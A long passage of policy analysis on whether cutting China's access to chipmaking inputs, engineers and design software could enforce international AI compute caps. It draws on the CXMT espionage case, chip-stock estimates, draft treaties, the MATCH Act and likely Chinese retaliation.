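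Prosecutors say CXMT had a written plan called Project Hefei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, which cites leaked court documents, CXMT's head of development drew it up around August 2016. He had previously led DRAM development at Samsung. The plan called for CXMT to obtain Samsung's process recipe by September, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish its own development in July 2017, and begin producing 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. The recipe had 620 steps and detailed the equipment and consumables for making the chips.

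In the same month, CXMT had apparently tried to make 18-nanometre chips from its engineers' memory. If it still wanted the written recipe, memory was probably not enough. Such a recipe is also much easier to protect than a person's experience, because an employer can control access to files and prosecutors can prove that someone copied them.

A former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, who had spent almost three decades at the company, testified that the recipe let CXMT skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*. In September 2026, while appealing a long prison sentence, a former manager admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. The confession fits the documents, though the manager may have hoped it would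 bring a lighter sentence.

유 reports a prison sentence of six years and four months in the case, and cites estimates that the damage to the Korean economy was in the tens of trillions of won. CXMT later won 5% to 10% of the world DRAM market, depending on the source. Punishing the engineers may deter others, but it did not take the process away from CXMT.

In a smaller case, the Seoul High Court in August 2026 upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked trade secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). The secrets concerned image sensors for devices such as phone cameras and laptops (Reuters, 2026, *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm*).

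The Wire China reports that a California judge overturned a jury's guilty verdict for economic espionage against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who stole documents about the company's AI chips.

Former ASML employees reportedly helped build an EUV prototype. Gilli and colleagues think hiring such people has the same limits as taking a machine apart, because engineers at ASML and its thousands of suppliers each hold only a small part of the knowledge.

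How much this slows China depends on whether its teams can fill the gaps at the same time. Suppose a scanner requires 40 specialities, China has recruited experts in 30 of them, and each of the other ten takes two years to learn by trial and error. Ten teams working in parallel would finish in two years, but they would need 20 years if each had to wait for the previous one. Gilli and colleagues' argument implies that teams would often have to wait, because a change in one component can disturb the others.

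### Whether governments can withdraw talent

A government has much more control over where engineers work next than over what they have already taught their colleagues.

| Source of skill | What a foreign government can do | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' visiting engineers | Order them to leave within days | What local technicians learned from them |
| Foreign citizens employed by Chinese companies | Require a licence, as the US does | Their notes, the colleagues they trained, and anyone who ignores the order |
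| Possible new recruits | Threaten prosecution or help employers to keep them | Anyone who goes anyway |
| Chinese citizens with foreign experience | Almost nothing once they return | Nearly all their knowledge |

Blocking new recruitment of engineers does little to factories that already work, but it can slow the next generation of chips because the technology keeps changing. Ten years after the Samsung leak, CXMT is still three to four years behind in high-bandwidth memory, and most of its HBM3E stacks fail. The leaked recipe helped it make ordinary DRAM, but stacking requires skills that SK Hynix and Samsung developed later.

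Gilli and colleagues recommend that allied governments try to counter Chinese recruiters and make it more attractive for engineers to stay. This seems more promising than prosecution, which usually comes after the knowledge has left. Doing this for every engineer would be expensive, though, and a recruiter needs only a few people in each speciality.

Knowledge is also an awkward reward for keeping to a compute limit, because nobody can take back what a training course has taught if the other country later breaks the agreement. A yearly licence key for design software is much better suited to a treaty, because the supplier could renew it for as long as inspectors were satisfied. But Huawei, the most important buyer for this purpose, has already learned to manage without one.

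### Estimated buffer and substitution times

Huawei's software buffer ran out long ago, and Chinese tools are already good enough for the chips that SMIC can make. A new ban would mainly affect Chinese designers that can still buy American software. They probably account for a minority of Chinese AI chips, since Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets about three-quarters of China's domestic HBM this year. These designers could keep using their tools for six months to three and a half years, depending on their contracts and whether suppliers could still issue license keys. Moving to Chinese tools might take them one to three years, or less if Huawei shared its tool chain.

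The time needed to replace foreign engineers depends on the work. Technicians in an established factory can probably cope without foreign visitors for six months to two years, and take over the visitors' routine work within one or two years. Developing a new process without foreign recruits takes longer. CXMT's planners allowed two years to reach production when they had a complete recipe, experienced staff and foreign machines they could buy freely. Without the recipe or the recruits, two to five years seems more likely.

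| What foreign governments cut off | Buffer time | Substitution time | Length of shortage or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for Huawei | Already over | Mostly complete for 7 nm | Little or none |
| Software for other Chinese designers | 6 months to 3½ years | 1 to 3 years | 0 to 2½ years, for new designs only |
| Visits by suppliers' engineers | 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 2 years | 0 to 1½ years |
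| Recruits for a new process | Up to 1 year | 2 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years, for the new process only |

These are rough judgements, especially in the last row. The figures for visits cover routine work and assume that spare parts still arrive.

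## Whether a supply cut can enforce a compute limit

The shortages estimated so far are all of new chips. If China lost its imports of photoresist or spare parts, it would make fewer accelerators, but the ones already in its data centres would keep running. A supply cut can therefore physically prevent a violation only if breaking the limit would take more chips than China already has.

### New chips and installed chips

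Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. If the estimate of roughly 1.3 million for compute that wasn't smuggled is right, the total is between 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

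*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. That figure may leave out some smuggled chips, which could be among the 3.4 million that belong to smaller or unknown owners.

Huawei's 2026 output of about 880,000 H100-equivalents brings China's stock to nearly 3 million. That total excludes this year's imports and other Chinese designers' chips, and it doesn't subtract chips that have failed. Three million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on peak operations alone, and the figure probably overstates what China could do with these chips because many of Huawei's have slow memory.

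Suppose China starts with 3 million H100-equivalents, adds 900,000 a year and loses 10% of its installed chips to failures each year. Suppose also that its factories have enough imported inputs to last one year after a cut. The failure rate and the one-year buffer are invented. The table gives the resulting stock in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Years after the cut | No cut | Output halves after one year | Output stops after one year |
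|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

If the cut halved output, China would have 24% fewer chips after four years than it would have had without the cut, but still more than it started with. Even if output stopped, the stock would take almost three years to fall back to its starting level. The cut would deprive China of more chips if output would otherwise have grown, as it does in most forecasts, but the chips already installed would not go out of use any faster.

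### What the proposed agreements would cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

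These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with three other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would require a licence from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup>. Both would also cap processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s running at their peak, and Aguirre sets it at 10<sup>20</sup>, or about 100,000.

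The draft treaty uses the chip supply chain mainly to count new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the factories that make the HBM and logic dies, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

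The draft would also have members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Each sale of equipment between members would need the Council's unanimous approval, because a factory can go on making chips for much longer than the few years a chip lasts. The United States could therefore veto a sale of ASML scanners to China without proving a violation. The draft's incomplete list of equipment does not mention photoresist, although losing it would affect Chinese factories sooner than losing access to new machines.

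Punishing China for a violation would be harder. The Council decides by consensus, so China could apparently block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Other members could still restrict trade on their own, since the draft expects them to try such measures before resorting to sabotage or force.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt in production as the last resort for keeping new chips out of unmonitored data centres. They think it is feasible because only a handful of companies make advanced logic dies, HBM and EUV machines, and they have in mind TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers. But SMIC makes Huawei's logic dies and doesn't need EUV machines to do it. Unless Beijing ordered the halt itself, foreign governments could stop production only by cutting off SMIC's imports and waiting for its stocks to run out. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how governments should respond to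 a violation they detect.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. If a training run uses 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip contributes:

0.4 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the chips it needs.

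| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Share of a stock of 3 million | Time Huawei needs to make them at its 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.01% | 3 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 0.1% | 29 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 1% | 12 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 290,000 | 10% | 4 months |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.9 million | 98% | 3.3 years |

If Chinese clusters reached only 20% of peak speed, every run would need twice as many chips. A developer willing to wait 300 days would need a third as many. Neither change would matter much for the smaller runs, since China has about 100 times as many chips as a 10<sup>26</sup> run requires.

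Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. If splitting the work did not slow it down, six such sites could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 100 days.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it takes to break it | What a supply cut does |
|---|---|---|
| Low cap on single runs (10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | 290 to 2,900 chips | Leaves the violator with ample chips |
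| High cap on single runs (10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP) | 29,000 to 290,000 chips | Matters only if most of the existing stock is under inspection |
| Cap on national stock | A large stock and continued production | Slows growth, but lowers the stock only over years |
| Cap on yearly production | Too many new chips in one year | Reduces production directly, after a delay |

Exceeding a low cap takes little hardware. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 290 needed for a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run would cost about $9 million. They would fit in three 12-metre shipping containers, since according to Koopmanschap and Barten, each can hold a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents with no noticeable external cooling. Enforcing such a cap therefore depends almost entirely on finding hidden chips and inspecting declared ones.

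A higher cap is easier to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. They also find that deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected. A 10<sup>27</sup> run would therefore be hard to hide at a single site, but a 10<sup>26</sup> run might escape notice, especially if the developer split it among smaller sites.

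A supply cut could physically prevent only runs too big for China's existing stock of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a forecast that developers could carry out a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030. Completing it in 100 days would take about 58 million H100-equivalents. Under the optimistic forecast, Chinese HBM would be enough for 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030. That would still leave China far short, and a supply cut would widen the gap. But a cap of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would allow runs 200 times as large as the highest limit in the four proposed bans.

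For a cap on national stock, the timing of the cut matters. Suppose the cap is 4 million H100-equivalents and the other assumptions are unchanged. With no cut, China would pass the cap in the second year. A cut that began now and halved output after one year would delay this until the seventh year, provided China had not replaced the imports by then. But if suppliers waited until China reached 4 million, the stock would grow to 4.5 million during the buffer year. Half of normal production would then be just enough to replace failed chips, so the stock would stay above the cap. Only a complete stop in production would bring the stock back to the cap, a little over two years after the cut began.

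Enforcing a cap would also require counting China's chips. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times its lowest, and the difference of 1.3 million chips is larger than many violations would be. China could increase its computing capacity without exceeding a cap on the number of chips by replacing old chips with faster ones, so the cap would have to apply to total capacity.

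A supply cut is best suited to enforcing a cap on yearly production. The draft treaty says such a cap should allow for replacing worn-out chips and modest growth. If 10% of a stock of 3 million H100-equivalents failed each year, China would need 300,000 a year to replace them, about a third of what Huawei makes now. A cap of 450,000 would allow for some growth, and a supply cut that halved Huawei's output would roughly enforce it.

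Suppliers might try to enforce a compute limit by rationing, selling China only enough to make the permitted number of chips. This would work badly for photoresist and scanner parts, because AI chips use only a small share of what China's factories consume, and Beijing could divert supplies from phone and car chips. Rationing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would work better, since it goes mainly into AI accelerators, but the United States has already banned its sale to China. A ration of Korean HBM would relax that ban, and it would limit production only until Chinese memory makers could supply the rest.

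### Whether a violation can finish before the cut takes effect

A 100-day training run is short compared with most of the buffer times estimated earlier. Suppose foreign intelligence services discover a forbidden run on its first day. Under the draft treaty, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council orders an inspection. Even if suppliers agreed to stop photoresist shipments a week after the discovery, Chinese factories would have enough for another three to six months. The run would end at about the time the first factory ran short. The cutoff would not affect the chips doing the training in any case, because finished chips need no photoresist.

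A supply cut has more time to work if the violator first has to accumulate chips. Suppose inspectors watch all of China's declared data centres, so a secret project has to divert newly made chips to a hidden site. If it took a tenth of Huawei's output, it would need about four months to collect enough chips for a 10<sup>26</sup> run and more than three years for a 10<sup>27</sup> run. If suppliers discovered the diversion in its first year, they could still reduce the number of chips available for the larger run.

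Even then, production would not stop at once. Suppose each Ascend chip spends five months in production, the time Epoch AI allows for a memory wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. At Huawei's 2026 rate, chips equal to about 370,000 H100s would be in production at any moment. If a cut prevented SMIC from starting new wafers but left it enough materials to finish those already started, those chips would be more than enough for a 10<sup>27</sup> run. A shortage of photoresist would leave many of those wafers unfinished, and a shortage of HBM would leave finished logic dies without the memory they need, so withholding these inputs is more useful against a sudden violation than withholding new machines.

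The same problem arises if a country leaves the treaty openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. If it refused, it could complete three consecutive 100-day runs before its notice expired.

Scher and colleagues discuss this danger in terms of "breakout time", the time a country needs to build a forbidden system after it decides to break the agreement. They say that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They still chose to allow chips under inspection so that people could keep using today's AI models.

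A supply cut would be more powerful under the stricter version, but it could stop a 10<sup>27</sup> run only if governments limited factory capacity as well as the stock of chips. If China were left with only 100,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei's factories could make the other 190,000 needed in about 11 weeks, and photoresist would last longer than that even by the shortest estimate.

Another way to control chips that are already installed is to make them depend on something other countries can withhold. Scher and colleagues suggest hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a country left the treaty, its chips would shut down, much as rented design software stops working when the license lapses. They expect reliable on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another one or two to fit to existing chips. But Huawei designs its own chips, so China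 would have to agree to install the locks and let foreigners confirm that they worked.

The draft treaty does not depend on trade measures to stop a run already in progress, because it also allows members to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the clusters or destroy them by military force. Members should normally try sanctions first but may skip them in an emergency.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

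Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table starts with a model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, and gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to train an equally capable one in a 100-day run.

| Years from now | Compute need falls threefold a year | Compute need falls sixtyfold a year |
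|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 490 |
| 2 | 3,300 | 8 |
| 4 | 360 | Less than 1 |

Even at the slower rate, a cap on single training runs would have to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within four or five years to prevent the same models from being trained. If the faster estimate is right, any chip-based cap would become unworkable within two years.

Supply cuts change the stock of chips much more slowly. In the earlier example, halving output left China with 24% fewer chips after four years. Threefold yearly algorithmic progress would offset that loss in three months. If output stopped completely, China would have about half as many chips as without a cut, and seven months of progress would make up the difference. At the sixtyfold rate, these times fall to about 25 days and two months. These calculations may understate the effect of a cut, because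 they assume that researchers would keep improving algorithms at the same pace with fewer chips for experiments.

Training efficiency can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. This is one reason their draft also bans research on more efficient training. If that ban held, chips would remain a useful measure of what a country could train, and a supply cut would keep more of its effect. But the ban would be harder to monitor than chip factories, because a few researchers can do this work on ordinary computers.

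Algorithms matter less to a government that mainly wants to keep a rival from getting ahead. If both sides can use the same methods, the one with fewer chips still trains weaker models and runs fewer copies of them. This is a good argument for export controls but a much weaker one for a treaty meant to prevent a particular kind of dangerous model, because such a model would be dangerous even if another country had a better one.

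### Whether a slow penalty can deter

The threat of a supply cut could deter a country from breaking a compute limit, even if the cut itself could not stop a violation. Belfield makes this case for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import advanced chips only if they followed agreed safety rules. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within a few years, or even months. A country that lost access would gradually fall behind, and it could regain access by complying again.

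The argument is weaker for a country that makes its own accelerators. China would not immediately lose its supply of new chips, and it is already used to working with less advanced ones. But it would lose much of its future growth and, under a servicing ban, possibly a large part of its ordinary chip industry.

Whether the threat of a supply cut works depends on what the violator expects to gain. If China's government expects the benefits of AI to come over decades, it needs a growing supply of chips to run models for companies and consumers, and losing that growth would hurt it. If it expects one forbidden model to bring a decisive military or scientific advantage within a year, a shortage that starts in two years may hardly matter. It might even hope that the new model would help its engineers replace the missing imports.

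A supply cut also cannot undo a completed training run. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Suppliers could therefore promise to resume deliveries if China destroyed a forbidden model, but they couldn't confirm that it had. Belfield's point about regaining access applies best to a cap on chips, because inspectors could watch the surplus being destroyed and suppliers could then resume deliveries.

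In a simple calculation, the delay weakens the threat only slightly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that other countries detect a violation and a 50% chance that suppliers then cut deliveries. To deter cheating, an immediate penalty would have to cause a loss at least 2.5 times the gain from cheating, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. If the penalty instead started two years later, and the government valued future losses 10% less for each year of delay, the loss would have to be about three times the gain.

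Doubts about whether suppliers will act matter more. With the same two-year delay, raising the chance that they act from 50% to 90% would reduce the loss needed for deterrence from three times the gain to about 1.7 times. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of a decisive advantage. Still, a coalition trying to deter a patient government would probably gain more by convincing it that every major supplier would take part than by finding an input that ran out a few months sooner.

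## Whether supplier governments would act together, and how China could retaliate

To threaten China with a supply cut, a coalition would need at least the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The best recent evidence of how these governments might behave is the MATCH Act, which would press the others to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Which government controls what

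| Input | Governments that could cut it off | If one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ASML scanners and servicing | Netherlands, and the US through American parts | The US could still block new machines, but Dutch engineers might go on repairing old ones |
| Nikon scanners | Japan | Nikon could take over some of ASML's Chinese sales |
| Etching and deposition machines | US and Japan | Chinese factories buy from the other country |
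| Photoresist | Japan, US and South Korea | Other suppliers fill part of the gap after months of testing |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, and the US through its export rules | Korean sales could resume if Seoul defied Washington |
| Bonding machines | Netherlands, Austria and US | Chinese factories switch suppliers |
| Design software | US | China has no comparable foreign supplier |

An ASML scanner combines Dutch stages, German lenses and Californian light sources, so the Dutch, German or American government could in principle stop its production alone. Germany could do this only by halting Zeiss's deliveries to ASML, which would also leave TSMC and Intel without new scanners. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron each sell complete etching machines, so cutting off the supply of those works only if the American and Japanese governments both take part.

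Suppose cutting off photoresist supplies needs three governments, and each is 80% likely to join. If they decide independently, the chance that all three join is only 51%. In practice they would watch one another, and one refusal would probably lead to others.

The US government has shown it can act without every supplier government's agreement. Its HBM ban covers memory made in South Korea, and the MATCH Act would apply the same method to chipmaking machines.

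### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April 2026. The original House text covers equipment that China cannot yet make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's, including all immersion DUV scanners and the machines that etch and fill the vertical holes in HBM. Suppliers could not sell this equipment anywhere in China except to existing foreign-owned factories, an exception that would protect the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

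Some Chinese companies would face a wider ban, under which nobody could sell them anything subject to US export rules. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* lists SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC, and the House text also covers Chinese toolmakers. The ban might apply to the Japanese components in Aishengna's scanners, and to photoresist if its maker used American technology.

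Allies would have 150 days to adopt the same restrictions. US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was making progress. After that, the US would impose the controls itself on exports from any country that had not complied.

The US would do so mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML's scanners and Tokyo Electron's etching machines all rely on some American technology. If either company defied the rule, the US could in theory fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from that technology.

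Cutting off ASML entirely would also hurt American chipmakers, which need its machines. The bill allows a narrower restriction on how foreign companies use essential American components. The US could let ASML have Cymer's light sources only for scanners going to countries other than China. This would work well for new machines, but it would not stop Dutch engineers from recalibrating scanners already in China.

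#### Servicing and deadlines

The bill has become milder since April. In June its lead sponsor, the Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)).

| | House bill, April | Baumgartner's amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
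| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to sell equipment | Officials refuse them | Officials normally refuse them |
| Licences to service equipment | Officials refuse them | Officials decide |

An April committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had already made the change on servicing. With that change, ASML's engineers could keep working in Chinese factories if officials approved, so the milder version may not result in a servicing ban at all.

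Longer deadlines also give China more time to stockpile. At the estimated 2025 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, Chinese companies could buy 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300 days. By the earlier estimate, China needs about 41 scanners to make AI chips at its 2026 volume, so it could buy enough during the June version's notice period, without counting the 343 it has already received. Both versions require officials to take steps against stockpiling before they extend the deadline, but not during the original period.

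#### The bill's progress

The MATCH Act's supporters attached it to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the act. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the act and two related bills on AI chips.

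In early December the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to the Dutch news site IO+ in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But on 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. He did not mention servicing in the remarks they reported.

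The bill is therefore closer to becoming law than Gallego's comment suggests, though both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. Even then, the restrictions on allied companies would not take effect for months.

### Why allies object

On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his government opposed the bill's reach over Dutch exports. He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). If the bill passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would discuss countermeasures with the EU. Dutch members of parliament have supported the government, and some want Europe-wide measures to protect ASML (快科技, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026).

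The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma also complained of a double standard, since the US lets Nvidia sell some AI chips to China while asking the Netherlands to give up sales of machines. The defence bill would partly address this complaint. McGuire said it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

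ASML has a lot of money at stake in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts its service revenue there at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and its total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. Techzine puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 33%, while *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at 27%. Losing its Chinese sales would hurt ASML, but the company could survive, especially while demand for AI chips keeps its other customers buying. Both versions of the bill call for officials to consider incentives for allies, but neither promises any money.

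John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that ASML will lose this market anyway, because he expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out. Senator Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, defended it as a way to use diplomacy and level the competition between American and allied companies, according to Manufacturing Dive. Moolenaar may be right in the long run, but ASML would still earn billions in the years before it was pushed out.

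The Dutch and Japanese governments have both imposed export controls beyond those in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses. These include the Dutch licence requirements for ASML's scanners. CSIS therefore goes too far in saying that neither government can do this, but it points out that new controls would need slow and difficult legislation in both countries. It adds that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to negotiate with them, has lost many of its most experienced staff.

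Some objections to the MATCH Act would not apply to a compute agreement. If the Dutch government helped write the agreement, it could hardly call enforcement an American intrusion. It might also accept a temporary loss of sales after a proven violation more easily than a permanent one. But only the United States and China would at first sit on the draft treaty's Executive Council, so the Netherlands and Japan would bear much of the cost of enforcing decisions they had no vote on.

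### How China could retaliate

China's best-known means of retaliation is withholding rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and special coatings. The 2025 software ban showed that the United States and China can use each other's dependencies as leverage in negotiations. The same kind of bargaining could undermine enforcement, because if China answered a supply cut by withholding rare earths, suppliers might restore deliveries before China had complied with the compute limit.

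Beijing can also target a single company. In July 2026 it added Sindlhauser Materials, a German coatings firm in ASML's supply chain, to its export-control list along with 13 other European companies. By October, Sindlhauser was at risk of going out of business within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. The EU was discussing lifting sanctions on a Chinese company accused of helping Russia in exchange for China lifting its restrictions on Sindlhauser.

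The EU would have to move first, with the consent of all its member states. The two sides also agreed to warn each other of future export restrictions. If that agreement covered an enforcement action, Chinese factories would have time to stockpile before supplies were cut.

A small supplier like Sindlhauser can be an effective target because ASML may have no quick replacement for it. China currently has a reason to hold back because it buys ASML's machines. A complete ban would remove that reason, since China would lose nothing more by disrupting production of machines it could no longer buy.

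The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of simple chips, spread further. CSIS recounts that the Dutch government took control of Nexperia in 2025, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated against it, and the resulting shortages contributed to shutdowns at Honda's factories in Mexico, although neither Honda nor Mexico was a party to the dispute.

#### China's new supply-chain rules

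In April 2026 the Chinese government issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security. CSIS says the regulations bring together previously separate legal powers, including export controls and measures against foreign sanctions. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

A foreign toolmaker such as ASML would then risk penalties in China if it stopped repairing scanners under contract, and in the United States if it continued. Beijing could target ASML's offices, staff and planned repair facilities in China. The company would probably still obey Washington, since it needs American parts and customers more than Chinese ones. But it would have a strong reason to lobby against the cut beforehand.

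China's Ministry of Commerce warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law. The Nexperia and Sindlhauser cases suggest that this warning is serious.

#### Dearer memory

A supply cut could raise memory prices even if China did not retaliate. CSIS warns that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely on ASML's equipment, and that losing their output would worsen a worldwide memory shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS says the shortage is expected to last well into the 2030s.

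CSIS does not estimate how much a cut would add to memory prices. If CXMT makes 8% of the world's DRAM and YMTC makes 14% of its NAND flash, a servicing ban that eventually halved their output would reduce world supply by 4% for DRAM and 7% for NAND. If each 1% of lost supply raised prices by 3% to 5%, DRAM prices would rise by 12% to 20% and NAND prices by 21% to 35%. The 3% to 5% figure is invented, but the real response could easily be this large because memory buyers have few substitutes.

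Data centres account for about 70% of memory demand this year, so American AI companies would pay much of the extra cost. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would earn more on every chip they sold, which might make the South Korean government more willing to join. But the Chinese government could retaliate against Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.

#### Who would feel the damage first

Sindlhauser was in danger within months after it lost its Chinese supplies. A servicing ban would probably take at least that long to reduce China's overall chip output, and could take years to affect its AI chip output. European companies could therefore be closing factories while Chinese factories still ran normally. Only a photoresist cutoff would work about as fast as China's retaliation.

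China's threats also lose force if it uses them too often. Every rare-earth cut-off gives foreign governments a reason to pay for other mines and refineries, just as a ban on scanners encourages Chinese toolmakers. A coalition could prepare by stockpiling rare earths and finding second suppliers for firms such as Sindlhauser. Doing this before an agreement took effect would make the coalition's own threat to cut supplies much more convincing.

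### Permanent denial and conditional supply

The MATCH Act would withhold equipment from China regardless of how China behaved. Under a compute agreement, supplier governments would need to allow sales as long as China respected the limit and stop them if it didn't.

The difference matters because China compares what happens if it cheats with what happens if it complies:

deterrent effect = (chance of a cut after cheating − chance of a cut despite complying) × loss from the cut.

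Under permanent denial, China is certain to lose its supplies whether it cheats or complies, so the threat deters nothing. The earlier example assumed a 40% chance of a cut after cheating and no risk for a country that complied. If China thought it had a 20% chance of losing its supplies even if it complied, the difference would shrink to 20 percentage points, and the loss needed for deterrence would double to five times the gain from cheating. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why assuring China that it will keep its supplies if it complies is as important as threatening to cut them if it cheats.

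#### What the laws allow

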